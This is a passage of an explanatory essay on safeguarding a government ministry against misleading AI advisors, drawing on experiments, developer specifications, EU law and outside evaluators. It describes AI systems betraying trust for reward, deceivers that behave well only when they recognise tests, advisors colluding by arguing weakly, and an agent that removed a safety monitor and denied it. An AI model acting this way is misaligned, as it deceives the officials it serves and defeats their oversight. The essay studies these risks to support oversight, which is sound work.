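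Training the AI system against real people would have taken far too long, so Dezfouli and colleagues trained it against a neural network that imitated human investors. They trained the network on the choices of 232 people who invested when the repayments were random, and who generally invested more after a generous repayment. They rewarded the AI system for the money it kept against this network, then had it play 209 new people.

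The system began with high repayments and then cut them sharply. If someone invested very little in the early rounds, it sometimes returned three quarters of the tripled sum to encourage them. In the last round, when their trust could no longer earn it anything, it returned nothing. It earned significantly more than random repayments did. Nobody had told it to win or betray people's trust. Its designers had rewarded it for its total earnings, and this strategy was the best it found for increasing them.

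The researchers also trained a second system to leave both players with equal earnings, and tested it on 155 people. When investments were small, this system also began with high repayments to build trust, then later returned amounts that would equalize earnings. An investor who had seen only a generous first round or two would have had trouble telling which system they were playing.

People played for about a cent per unit, so they had little reason to be on their guard, and the system moved money instead of giving advice. It also needed data on how people behave in exactly this game. An AI advisor with years of records of one minister's decisions would have comparable data about her, though that doesn't mean anyone would train it to exploit them. George, Iyer and colleagues have since used much smaller and more readable networks in *Attractor Inversion* to study how such systems steer people,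 and propose a method for auditing whether a pattern of rewards is covertly steering them.

### Testing an AI advisor's motives

These games only partly fit an AI advisor. They describe an advisor that has stable aims and plans ahead, and an AI system may do neither. It could also give terrible advice on a major decision because nothing in its training or record resembled that decision. If a system has forecast ordinary flu seasons correctly for ten years, that is little evidence of how it would handle a new virus, even if it shares the minister's aims exactly.

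An AI advisor can also serve many more decision makers than a human one can. A courtier who betrayed one king could sometimes find work with another who hadn't heard about it. If the same AI system advises a hundred ministries that share what they learn, it could lose the trust of all of them by lying to one, so a small deception is riskier for it than for a human advisor. But that risk might also lead it to wait for a moment when it could mislead many of them at once.

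The most useful difference is that people can copy an AI system. A king could tempt his courtier with a fake conspiracy only once or twice before the courtier caught on. A developer can test thousands of copies of a system in staged situations where deception seems to offer a large gain, and no copy needs to remember the others' tests. In principle this solves the problem in Sobel's game, because the minister can see what the system does when the stakes are high without waiting for a real hospital decision.

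However, the test works only if the deceiver believes the situation is real. AI developers and government institutes already run such tests, and recent models may recognize some of them. Suppose the minister is 90% sure that a system is sound, and that a deceiver would behave well if it recognized the test and badly if it did not. The table shows how sure she should be after the system passes.

| Chance that a deceiver recognizes a test | After one test | After 20 tests, if it recognizes each one independently |
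|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 94.7% | 99.9999% |
| 90% | 90.9% | 98.7% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

Tests by the same team tend to share flaws, such as documents that are too tidy or a temptation that is too convenient. The right-hand column assumes independent tests, in which case even a deceiver that spots nine in ten will probably miss at least one of twenty. If the same clue reveals all twenty, they provide no more evidence than one, and the minister should be 90.9% sure instead of 98.7%. Running the tests on a thousand copies would not help either.

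Testers also have to guess what would tempt the system. Sobel's enemy wants the opposite of what the decision maker wants, so any important decision would tempt it. But a system that cares only about the regulation of AI would pass any number of tests about hospitals without having to pretend. Some temptations are also hard to stage convincingly. For example, a deceiver waiting for control over a country's emergency powers may be able to check the news to see whether there is an emergency.

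A system that can't tell tests from real decisions may behave well in both. Suppose a deceiver would gain $10 million from a successful lie and lose future influence worth $1 million if it lied in a test. If more than ten in every eleven tempting situations are tests, it would lose more than it gained by lying, on average, so it tells the truth every time. The minister gets honest advice on the real decisions, but a sound system would have produced the same test results, so she is still only 90% sure of its motives. The good advice may stop as soon as the system learns to tell tests from real decisions.

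## Safeguards in the way a decision is made

A minister who can't establish her AI system's motives can still change how she uses its advice. Most methods for doing this have been tested only in short laboratory experiments, such as single-session studies of answering before seeing the advice, adjusting explanations to the user's trust, and debates between AI systems. Airport screeners and nuclear reactor operators have worked for years with planted errors and compulsory practice, but the evidence doesn't isolate how much these rules help. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a similar gap in research on overseeing AI, which consists largely of theory and controlled studies of artificial tasks.

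### Keeping score

Scoring advice means recording each recommendation, what the ministry decided and, later, what happened. This guards against unearned trust. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people relied less on an advisor with a bad record only when they learned the right answers, and officials who keep no records may never learn them.

The ministry needs to score many recommendations to reliably detect a rise in the error rate. Suppose it tolerates an error rate of 1% and opens an inquiry if it finds three or more errors among 100 scored recommendations. If the error rate has risen to 5%, it will open an inquiry 88% of the time, and if the rate is still 1%, it will do so 8% of the time. If it scores only 20 recommendations under the same rule, it will detect the rise to 5% just 8% of the time.

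The ministry should also check whether its officials were right each time they rejected advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time. They rejected 39% of its wrong advice and 28% of its correct advice, so about two in three rejections were mistakes. Showing them more detail and explanations changed how often they followed the AI, but not how well they told good advice from bad. Officials with a similar record might be proud of their independence if nobody counted their mistakes.

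Keeping a log takes little effort, but some results take years to appear and others never do. When deciding whether to close a clinic, for example, the ministry can ask for forecasts it can check within months, such as how much further patients will travel. A misaligned advisor could still lie only about things nobody can check, much as the experts in Tergiman and Villeval's experiment did.

### Answering before seeing the advice

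Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt quick judgments, a technique called cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a substitute. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds for them, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it.

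| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps prevented some overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than they would have without it. The experiment found no detectable difference between the three steps, so it can't show that answering first works better than waiting. People tended to dislike the designs that protected them most, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited more. A minister in a hurry may therefore drop the step even when she needs it.

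In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters if doctors see an AI's opinion before or after giving their own answer. They gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. Doctors scored 85% on average when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they answered first, and 75% without AI. Chance could explain the difference between the first two scores, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 percentage points better than those who answered first. Among doctors who followed the instructions, answering first added about a minute and a half per case.

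Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI was copying the doctors. They had told it to analyze each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, which it could see. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% for the same cases when it hadn't seen any answers. A minister who types her view into the chat window may therefore get it back as apparent confirmation, so she should write it somewhere the system can't read.

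Writing down a guess before seeing the AI's answer gives a decision maker little protection. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered first and then saw an AI's prediction. When the two differed, people switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time if they were least confident in their own, and 36% of the time if they were most confident. *Who Does What?* (2026) also cites work in which steps meant to force people to think may have made them more inclined to accept a machine's errors. A ministry could also reward accuracy. In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, small payments for accuracy made people defer somewhat less.

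Requiring officials to give their own answer before they see the AI's should help preserve their judgment by making them practice, but nobody has followed people for long enough to find out. It could also expose a slanted recommendation. However, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026), researchers don't seem to have tested forcing steps like this one against an AI that manipulates people over a long conversation.

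### Adjusting the advice to the user's trust

Someone who already distrusts an advisor doesn't need a warning about it. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested whether an AI could challenge people only when they trusted it too much. Members of the public answered 30 science questions, and doctors diagnosed 30 written cases. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer, made a final choice, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

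Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. They learned the correct diagnosis after every case, but this feedback alone did not keep them alert.

Srinivasan and Thomason then had the AI give reasons why it might be wrong whenever a user's trust was above 8. In those moments, overreliance fell by 10–23% and accuracy rose by 8–20%. Giving the same reasons every time helped less, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely. On the science questions, a compulsory ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced overreliance. Most groups had only 20 or 30 people, and the 30 decisions are little evidence of how a minister would respond after a year of seeing such warnings.

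The method also depends on users reporting their trust after every decision, because the researchers couldn't predict trust well from behavior. An honest but fallible system could use these reports to warn the minister when she is least careful, but a misaligned system, which would also write the warnings, could use the reports to choose when to mislead her.

### Planting errors

Airport screeners rarely see a real bomb, so many airports use software that inserts stored images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes this method. When a screener spots one of these images, the software shows a message that it was a test. Supervisors can track each screener's score and send those who fall below a standard for more training.

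Planted targets may also make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a rare letter among similar shapes. In one experiment, students found 68% of the real targets without planted ones and 76% with them. The benefit seemed to come from making targets feel more common, which is consistent with the earlier finding that people watch a machine better when its reliability varies.

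But the benefit extended only to the kind of target the researchers planted. In another experiment, 160 students looked for both T and O. When every planted letter was a T, they got better at finding T but no better at finding O. Officials who keep finding planted arithmetic mistakes may likewise get better at checking arithmetic but no better at noticing a biased choice of method.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes drills to test whether people rely too heavily on AI advice. An investigator secretly adds a mistake that the user could have avoided by working alone, then checks whether the user rejects it. Someone must stop any resulting bad decision before it does harm, and Hunter and colleagues would never run such a drill in live nuclear command. They also warn that staff may become anxious, start rejecting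 good advice or switch to AI tools that nobody monitors. The paper doesn't test whether the drills improve oversight.

Convincing test errors are hard to write. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The AI models found the first set immediately because the errors were too basic, and making better ones required deleting information as well as adding mistakes. A ministry testing its officials this way also has to include sound recommendations, since an official who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Asking its AI system to write the errors would show a misaligned system what the auditors are looking for.

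### Working without the advisor

Regular work without the advisor is meant to keep people's own judgment from fading. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, describe professions that require practice. To keep active status, an American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months. An operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. Airline pilots need three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days.

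Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters. In a study of 126 airline pilots that Gan and Gan cite, recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well pilots handled a manual approach. Pilots who fly more may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that practice made them better. The Polish doctors whose unaided detection rate fell were already working without AI on some days, so if AI caused the fall, those days were not enough to prevent it.

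Gan and Gan also model an organization that pays for practice only as long as it reduces expected costs. With a mediocre automated checker, people and checker together detect 86.8% of errors, and people alone detect 75.0% when the checker first fails. With an excellent checker, detection rises to 99.3% while the checker works, but the organization then stops routine practice, and its people detect only 21.5% when the checker fails. These numbers come from assumptions, not measurements, but they show how an organization can lose the skill to detect errors without the checker, even if it isn't careless and bears the full cost of its errors.

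Retraining officials after the AI advisor fails may come too late. Suppose they lose 10% of their skill each month without practice, and retraining takes four months to help. To still meet the minimum standard at the fourth monthly decision, they must start at 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.37, times that standard. Officials who only just meet the standard when the advisor fails will fall below it the next month.

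Unaided work takes time and loses the system's accuracy. The ministry can avoid much of that loss by having forecasters finish their own estimates before opening the system's, then using the better forecast for the real order. The forecasters still get practice and can compare their estimates with the system's, but they will probably put in less effort if they know that nobody will use theirs.

### Second opinions and debate

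Asking another person can make the minister more cautious about the AI's advice without making her better at telling good advice from bad. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people who saw other people's judgments relied less on an AI whether it was right or wrong, and rejected more of its good advice. The value of a second opinion depends on who gives it, what they have already seen and what the ministry does when opinions differ.

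In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined a procedure in which a person and an AI answer separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. They simulated it using more than 41,000 decisions from earlier studies, on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos. The procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, and it needed the second person in 22–49% of cases, depending on the task.

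When the AI was wrong, however, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. It did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time and the second person often supported the AI. With a much better AI, the procedure could be less accurate than the AI alone. If the system were right 95% of the time and each official 70%, as in the earlier example, and their mistakes were independent, the procedure would be right 89% of the time. The ministry would do better to follow the system every time, or to investigate disagreements instead of voting on them.

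In an AI debate, two systems argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. Researchers proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They usually compare it with "consultancy", in which one AI argues for a single answer that is wrong half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early experiments. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped human judges more than consultancy did when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges in that setting, but a stronger consultant made judges less accurate because they agreed with it more often. Results were less consistent when there was no hidden text to quote.

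Newer experiments have tested whether debate can correct what people already believe. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after an AI debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after talking to a single AI advisor. Among people who started with mainstream scientific views, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with the single advisor, so one persuasive AI could talk people out of correct answers.

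Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on subjects such as supersonic aircraft, choosing participants so that about half began with a false general belief. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single advisor. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and the gap between the two final scores could be due to chance. Pooling several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, and letting the judges discuss the question together added nothing.

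An advisor that is right 99% of the time makes a score of 58% or even 70% look poor. These experiments made the single advisor wrong half the time, which is useful for studying deception but very unlike a minister's experience. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Confirmation bias*. They told 192 people that their AI was usually right, and it was right on three questions out of four. Half the participants read the AI's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it.

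People who read both sides moved less towards the AI's preferred answer and were more accurate when the AI was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not reliably higher. Across both groups, people were right 71% of the time after consulting the AI, compared with 75% for the AI alone. For a minister with a reliable system, a debate is therefore more useful for finding weak points to investigate than for deciding which side is right.

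### Why two advisors may make the same mistake

If two AI systems are each wrong on 1% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on one question in 10,000. If they share half their errors, both will be wrong on one in 200. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong answer. The overlap was substantial, and greater among more accurate models. Developers train many models on similar text with similar methods, so a false claim that is common online can mislead several of them.

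Two advisors can also mislead the minister together because they have the same aim. A system trying to win a debate will expose its opponent's lies. But if both systems would benefit from the same decision, the one assigned to oppose it can argue weakly, as the AI in Rushing's story did when it gave the politician the weakest counterarguments available. Two copies of one model may well share any hidden aims it has. A system from another developer is safer, but it could still have similar aims if both developers reward similar behavior in training.

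Carro and colleagues found that mixing models can help when AI systems judge debates. Panels of seven copies of one model went from 50.9% to 48.1% accuracy after discussing a debate, a change that could be due to chance. Panels of seven drawn from different models, which also had different personas, improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. In three-judge panels of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often (26%) than a wrong one (18%). A ministry that lets its AI advisors read each other's opinions before answering may therefore lose a correct dissent.

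### A ministry that buys equipment

Suppose the health ministry awards 400 contracts a year for things like ambulances and vaccine refrigerators. Its AI system reads the bids and recommends a winner for each contract, and eight of its recommendations are bad. The ministry adopts three safeguards. On 100 contracts chosen at random, an official ranks the bids before seeing the advice. A system from another developer ranks the bids for all 400 contracts without seeing the first system's recommendation. Auditors plant 20 bad recommendations during the year and stop any contract that would result.

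If the second system shares half of the first one's errors, it will disagree with four of the eight bad recommendations. If it also disagrees with 5% of the good ones, officials will have about 20 false alarms to investigate. Of the four bad recommendations it misses, an average of one will be among the contracts that officials rank themselves. If they notice a problem 60% of the time, the two safeguards together will flag an average of 4.6 of the eight bad recommendations. The officials' rankings may cause another 20 or so false alarms if they differ from a fifth of the good recommendations for those contracts.

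The planted errors won't expose any of the eight directly, but they show how officials respond to a warning. If officials reject 12 of the 20 planted recommendations, the ministry can expect them to stop about 2.8 of the 4.6 it flagged, so more than five of the eight would still get through. With only 20 tests, the officials' true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

| Bad recommendation | Official ranks bids first | Second AI system | Planted errors |
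|---|---|---|---|
| The system compares one price with tax to another without it | Likely to expose it, if the contract is in the sample | Likely to expose it | Help officials notice it, if auditors plant similar mistakes |
| A supplier submits a convincing forged safety certificate | Exposes it only if the official contacts the issuer | May accept the same forgery | Help only if auditors also plant forgeries |
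| The system slants its advice on the year's largest contract | One chance in four of covering it | May expose it, unless it has the same aim | Unlikely to help if the slant is subtle |
| The system proposes a reasonable scoring rule that favors one supplier | Misses it if the official uses the same rule | May accept the rule | Offer little help, because the rule contains no mistake |

The ministry can improve its chances by always having an official rank the bids for the largest contracts. But fast delivery and low running costs are both sensible to reward, and choosing between them may decide who wins. Officials should therefore write the scoring rule before anyone consults an AI system.

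## Safeguards in the advisor's design, in law and in institutions

The ministry controls its own procedures, but developers train the AI system it consults. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document on how their models should treat people who rely on them. Lawmakers and outside reviewers add other constraints.

### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, tells Claude not to encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can simply supply it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their own skills.

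Askell and colleagues also accept that people depend on sources they can't check, such as doctors and encyclopedias. They consider this healthy if the source is reliable and people's trust would respond to a change in its reliability. Unchecked influence fails the second condition, which Claude can't meet by itself because it depends partly on whether the ministry tracks how accurate Claude's advice is. The constitution also describes a warning sign of manipulation, which is that Claude is trying to influence someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable telling them about.

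OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The October 2026 edition, introduced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has five main values. One is human agency, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), if a request conflicts with a user's stated wish to learn a skill, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let her choose between handing over the work and doing it together. It should not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

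In one of the Spec's examples, a user who once asked the model not to let him order sweets on impulse now wants a chocolate cake. Placing the order at once would ignore his earlier request, and refusing would take it too far. The model should ask whether he means to make an exception or would rather wait. A minister could use this by telling her system to always ask for her estimate before giving its own. If she demanded the system's number straight away on a busy day, it should check whether she meant to skip that step.

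OpenAI doesn't want the model to make such decisions for people. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that allows the model to point out consequences a user has overlooked, but not to treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has made. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* applies the same idea to society. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. An advisor that secretly steered a minister towards policies it thought best for her country would therefore break the rules even if it was right.

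Anthropic and OpenAI both give human oversight a higher priority than most other aims. Askell and colleagues ask Claude not to undermine appropriate oversight even when it is confident in its own reasoning. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's models must cooperate when authorized people monitor, correct, replace or stop them, and must not hide relevant information. Users and businesses cannot override this rule, although they can change most of the other rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, which are defaults.

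Neither document deals well with a minister who becomes dependent without ever objecting. She has never said she wants to keep her forecasters in practice, and if asked on any given day, she would endorse using the system for that day's vaccine order. Hundreds of such decisions could leave her unable to manage without it. Mowshowitz criticizes many of the Spec's new examples because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once, which gives the model little guidance on hard cases like this one.

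The minister may also not know whose instructions the system is following. Askell and colleagues let businesses that build products on Claude give it instructions that users can't see. Claude should generally follow an unusual instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, though it should be more suspicious of potentially harmful ones. If a contractor sold the ministry an advisor with an instruction to mildly favor certain suppliers, the instruction would probably pass this test. The agent in Anthropic's trial with the farming cooperative got its leanings in the same way.

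The Model Spec of October 2025 forbids the model to help with messages designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups, such as a letter that plays on a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor (OpenAI, 2025). This rule covers messages that users want to send to other people, but not a slant in the advice that users themselves receive.

### Do the models comply?

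These documents describe what the developers want, and both companies admit that their models fall short of it. Askell and colleagues write that training is difficult and that Claude's behavior may not always reflect the constitution. They wrote the constitution for general-access models, so it might not fully fit a specialized one. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. A week before the Spec's new edition came out, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

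*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements about how models should behave. Each developer's own models judged whether the answers complied with that developer's rules. These judges might well share the blind spots of the models they judged, but the test still found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether AI assistants support human agency, for example by encouraging learning and leaving important decisions to the user. It found that support was generally low to moderate. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of the user's values. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies. Such tests also score individual responses, so even a perfect score would not show whether a minister could still do without the system after five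 years.

### Disclosing doubts, alternatives and leanings

An advisor can help people judge its advice by stating how sure it is. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a simulated AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and got more answers right. This works only if the advisor expresses doubt about the answers it gets wrong, and an advisor that gains from being believed has a reason not to express doubt.

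An advisor can also name the options it rejected. 日本時事新聞 reports that when several methods are reasonable and the user would probably want to compare them, OpenAI asks its model to set out the important trade-offs briefly. In the farming trial, the analysts would have learned from such a note that measuring yield per hectare and measuring it per unit of cost were both defensible. But the agent could still have presented stronger arguments for the measure it favored.

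Disclosing a leaning is harder, because an AI system may be unable to detect its own. Outsiders can measure it by asking fresh copies of the system the same question many times, as Anthropic's researchers did with the agent in the farming trial. A ministry could do this before a major evaluation and attach a tally of the answers to the report, so the minister would see which choices came from the system's habits.

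An advisor's disclosure of its own conflict of interest can backfire. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments, including some in which people chose between two lotteries and their advisor gained if they took the worse one. When the advisor disclosed this, people trusted the advice less but could feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would deny the advisor a benefit they both knew about. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

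The closest test with AI is the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, in which disclosing a bank's interest did not change its chatbot's influence. People may feel little obligation to a chatbot, and they usually consult one in private, so the social pressure that Sah and colleagues found may never arise. A warning can still fail because the chatbot's arguments seem good or because the reader has no other way to compare the funds. But ministers sometimes decide in meetings, where rejecting the system's recommendation may look like an insult to the senior official who presented it.

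### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Developers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

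These rules are not yet in force for most systems. They were due to apply from August 2026 to high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Amendments in 2026 postponed the rules to December 2, 2027 for these uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, Article 14 would probably not apply to the health minister's system. The Act regulates decisions about individuals much more closely than advice to people in government. Its list of high-risk uses covers AI that judges whether a particular patient is eligible for public healthcare, but not AI that forecasts vaccine demand or recommends closing a village's only clinic, even though the second kind of advice can affect many more people.

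The AI Act requires developers to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that much of this bias comes from the setting in which people work, which developers don't control. They add that it is hard to prove in court whether someone was aware of the bias. Awareness may not be enough either, since some students in the spacecraft experiment followed a wrong diagnosis despite a warning.

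Ben Green made a broader case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. Officials often can't tell which of an algorithm's outputs are mistaken. Green thought the rules could also do harm, because a government can defend a doubtful algorithm by pointing to the person overseeing it, and that person takes the blame when it fails. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could use the algorithm.

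In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price partly answer Green by arguing that a person can be useful without catching errors. She can slow a process down, explain a decision to those it affects or take responsibility for it. They want lawmakers to specify which of these jobs she should do and give her what she needs to do it. This is a good reason to keep an official in the process, but it doesn't answer Green on whether she would notice bad advice, the point that matters most for unchecked influence.

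Later evidence mostly supports Green on that point. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run for the European Commission's research service with 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. However, the coding and food experiments show that oversight can catch some errors when people know the subject or have to stop and think. Green's proposal allows for this, since an agency could use such test results to justify its system. But the agency would have to repeat the tests as its staff and the AI changed, and few legislatures have the time to review them.

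### Institutions around the advisor

A second supplier can disagree with the first, and it can also take over if the first one fails. Suppose a failing system does $100,000 of damage a week. Finding and installing a replacement takes 26 weeks, while a supplier that already handles a tenth of the work could take over in two. Having that supplier ready saves $2.4 million per failure. If the main system fails once in ten years, it is worth paying up to $240,000 a year for this, though in nine years out of ten the money will seem wasted. The ministry also has to check that the second company isn't reselling the first one's model under another name.

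The ministry can also keep the advisor away from some subjects, most obviously those where an AI system seeking influence would have the most to gain, such as its own contract, the regulation of AI and the appointment of the people who review it. This helps against a deceptive system whose goals concern only AI policy, but the ministry loses good advice on these subjects. The boundary is also hard to enforce, since a recommendation to cut the forecasting staff may look like ordinary budget advice while making the ministry more dependent on the system.

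A reviewer is useful only if she could do her work without the advisor. A national audit office with its own analysts and its own access to hospital records might meet this condition, but not if it used the same AI system to summarize the records. This independence requires more than a contract clause, because the office has to pay people to know the subject well enough to disagree with the advisor.

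Outside evaluators are beginning to inspect how developers train their models, which no ministry can do. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access similar to that of its own employees. The company compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

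OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Evaluators with this kind of access could look for evidence about motives that a record of good advice can't provide, such as what a developer rewarded in training or how a model behaved in unpublished tests.

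These evaluators work by agreement with the companies they examine, whereas bank examiners have legal powers, and even those may not be enough. In 2009, David Beim of Columbia University reviewed supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its examiners deferred too much to the banks. People who spend years inside a company that treats them well and gives them the information they rely on can come to trust it for the same reasons a minister trusts her advisor. METR also works with both companies, so a blind spot in its methods could affect the assessment of two competing suppliers. Evaluators inside a laboratory also can't see whether a health ministry has stopped reading the recommendations it approves.

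### Competition and the advisors in use now

One argument that competition will wear these safeguards down is that the organizations they bind can often loosen them. Between August and October 2026, OpenAI changed its rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from one that nobody can override to one that users can override. The European Union postponed its oversight rules before they had applied to any high-risk system. Laboratories can decline to renew an agreement with an evaluator. Buyers may not resist either, since people tend to dislike the designs that protect them best. A developer whose model asked busy officials for their own estimate before answering could lose them to a rival whose model answered immediately. OpenAI argues that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, but choice protects a ministry's independence only if the ministry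 is willing to choose a protective design despite its drawbacks.

These examples are less bleak when examined in detail. Mowshowitz regrets the change to the side-effects rule but reports that Claude Opus thinks it makes no practical difference, because users could already permit such effects. The same edition also added the rule on cooperating with oversight at the top level. The European Union changed the dates but kept the requirement for human oversight.

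The safeguards may also not need to be very strong for the advisors in use now. It is enough that someone notices a pattern of bad advice before it does great harm and that the ministry can act on it, even if some bad recommendations get through. Many officials still know how to do the work themselves, several companies sell competing systems, and a wrong vaccine forecast shows up within months. The English police force's mistake about football fans also came to light without any rule written for AI advisors.

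That argument is convincing for vaccine orders and similar decisions, where a ministry that tracks its results and has a second supplier ready can probably correct its mistakes. It is much weaker for choices like those in the farming trial, where there is no error to discover. The argument also depends on officials who learned to forecast before the system arrived, and the ministry will have fewer capable forecasters every year unless it trains new ones.
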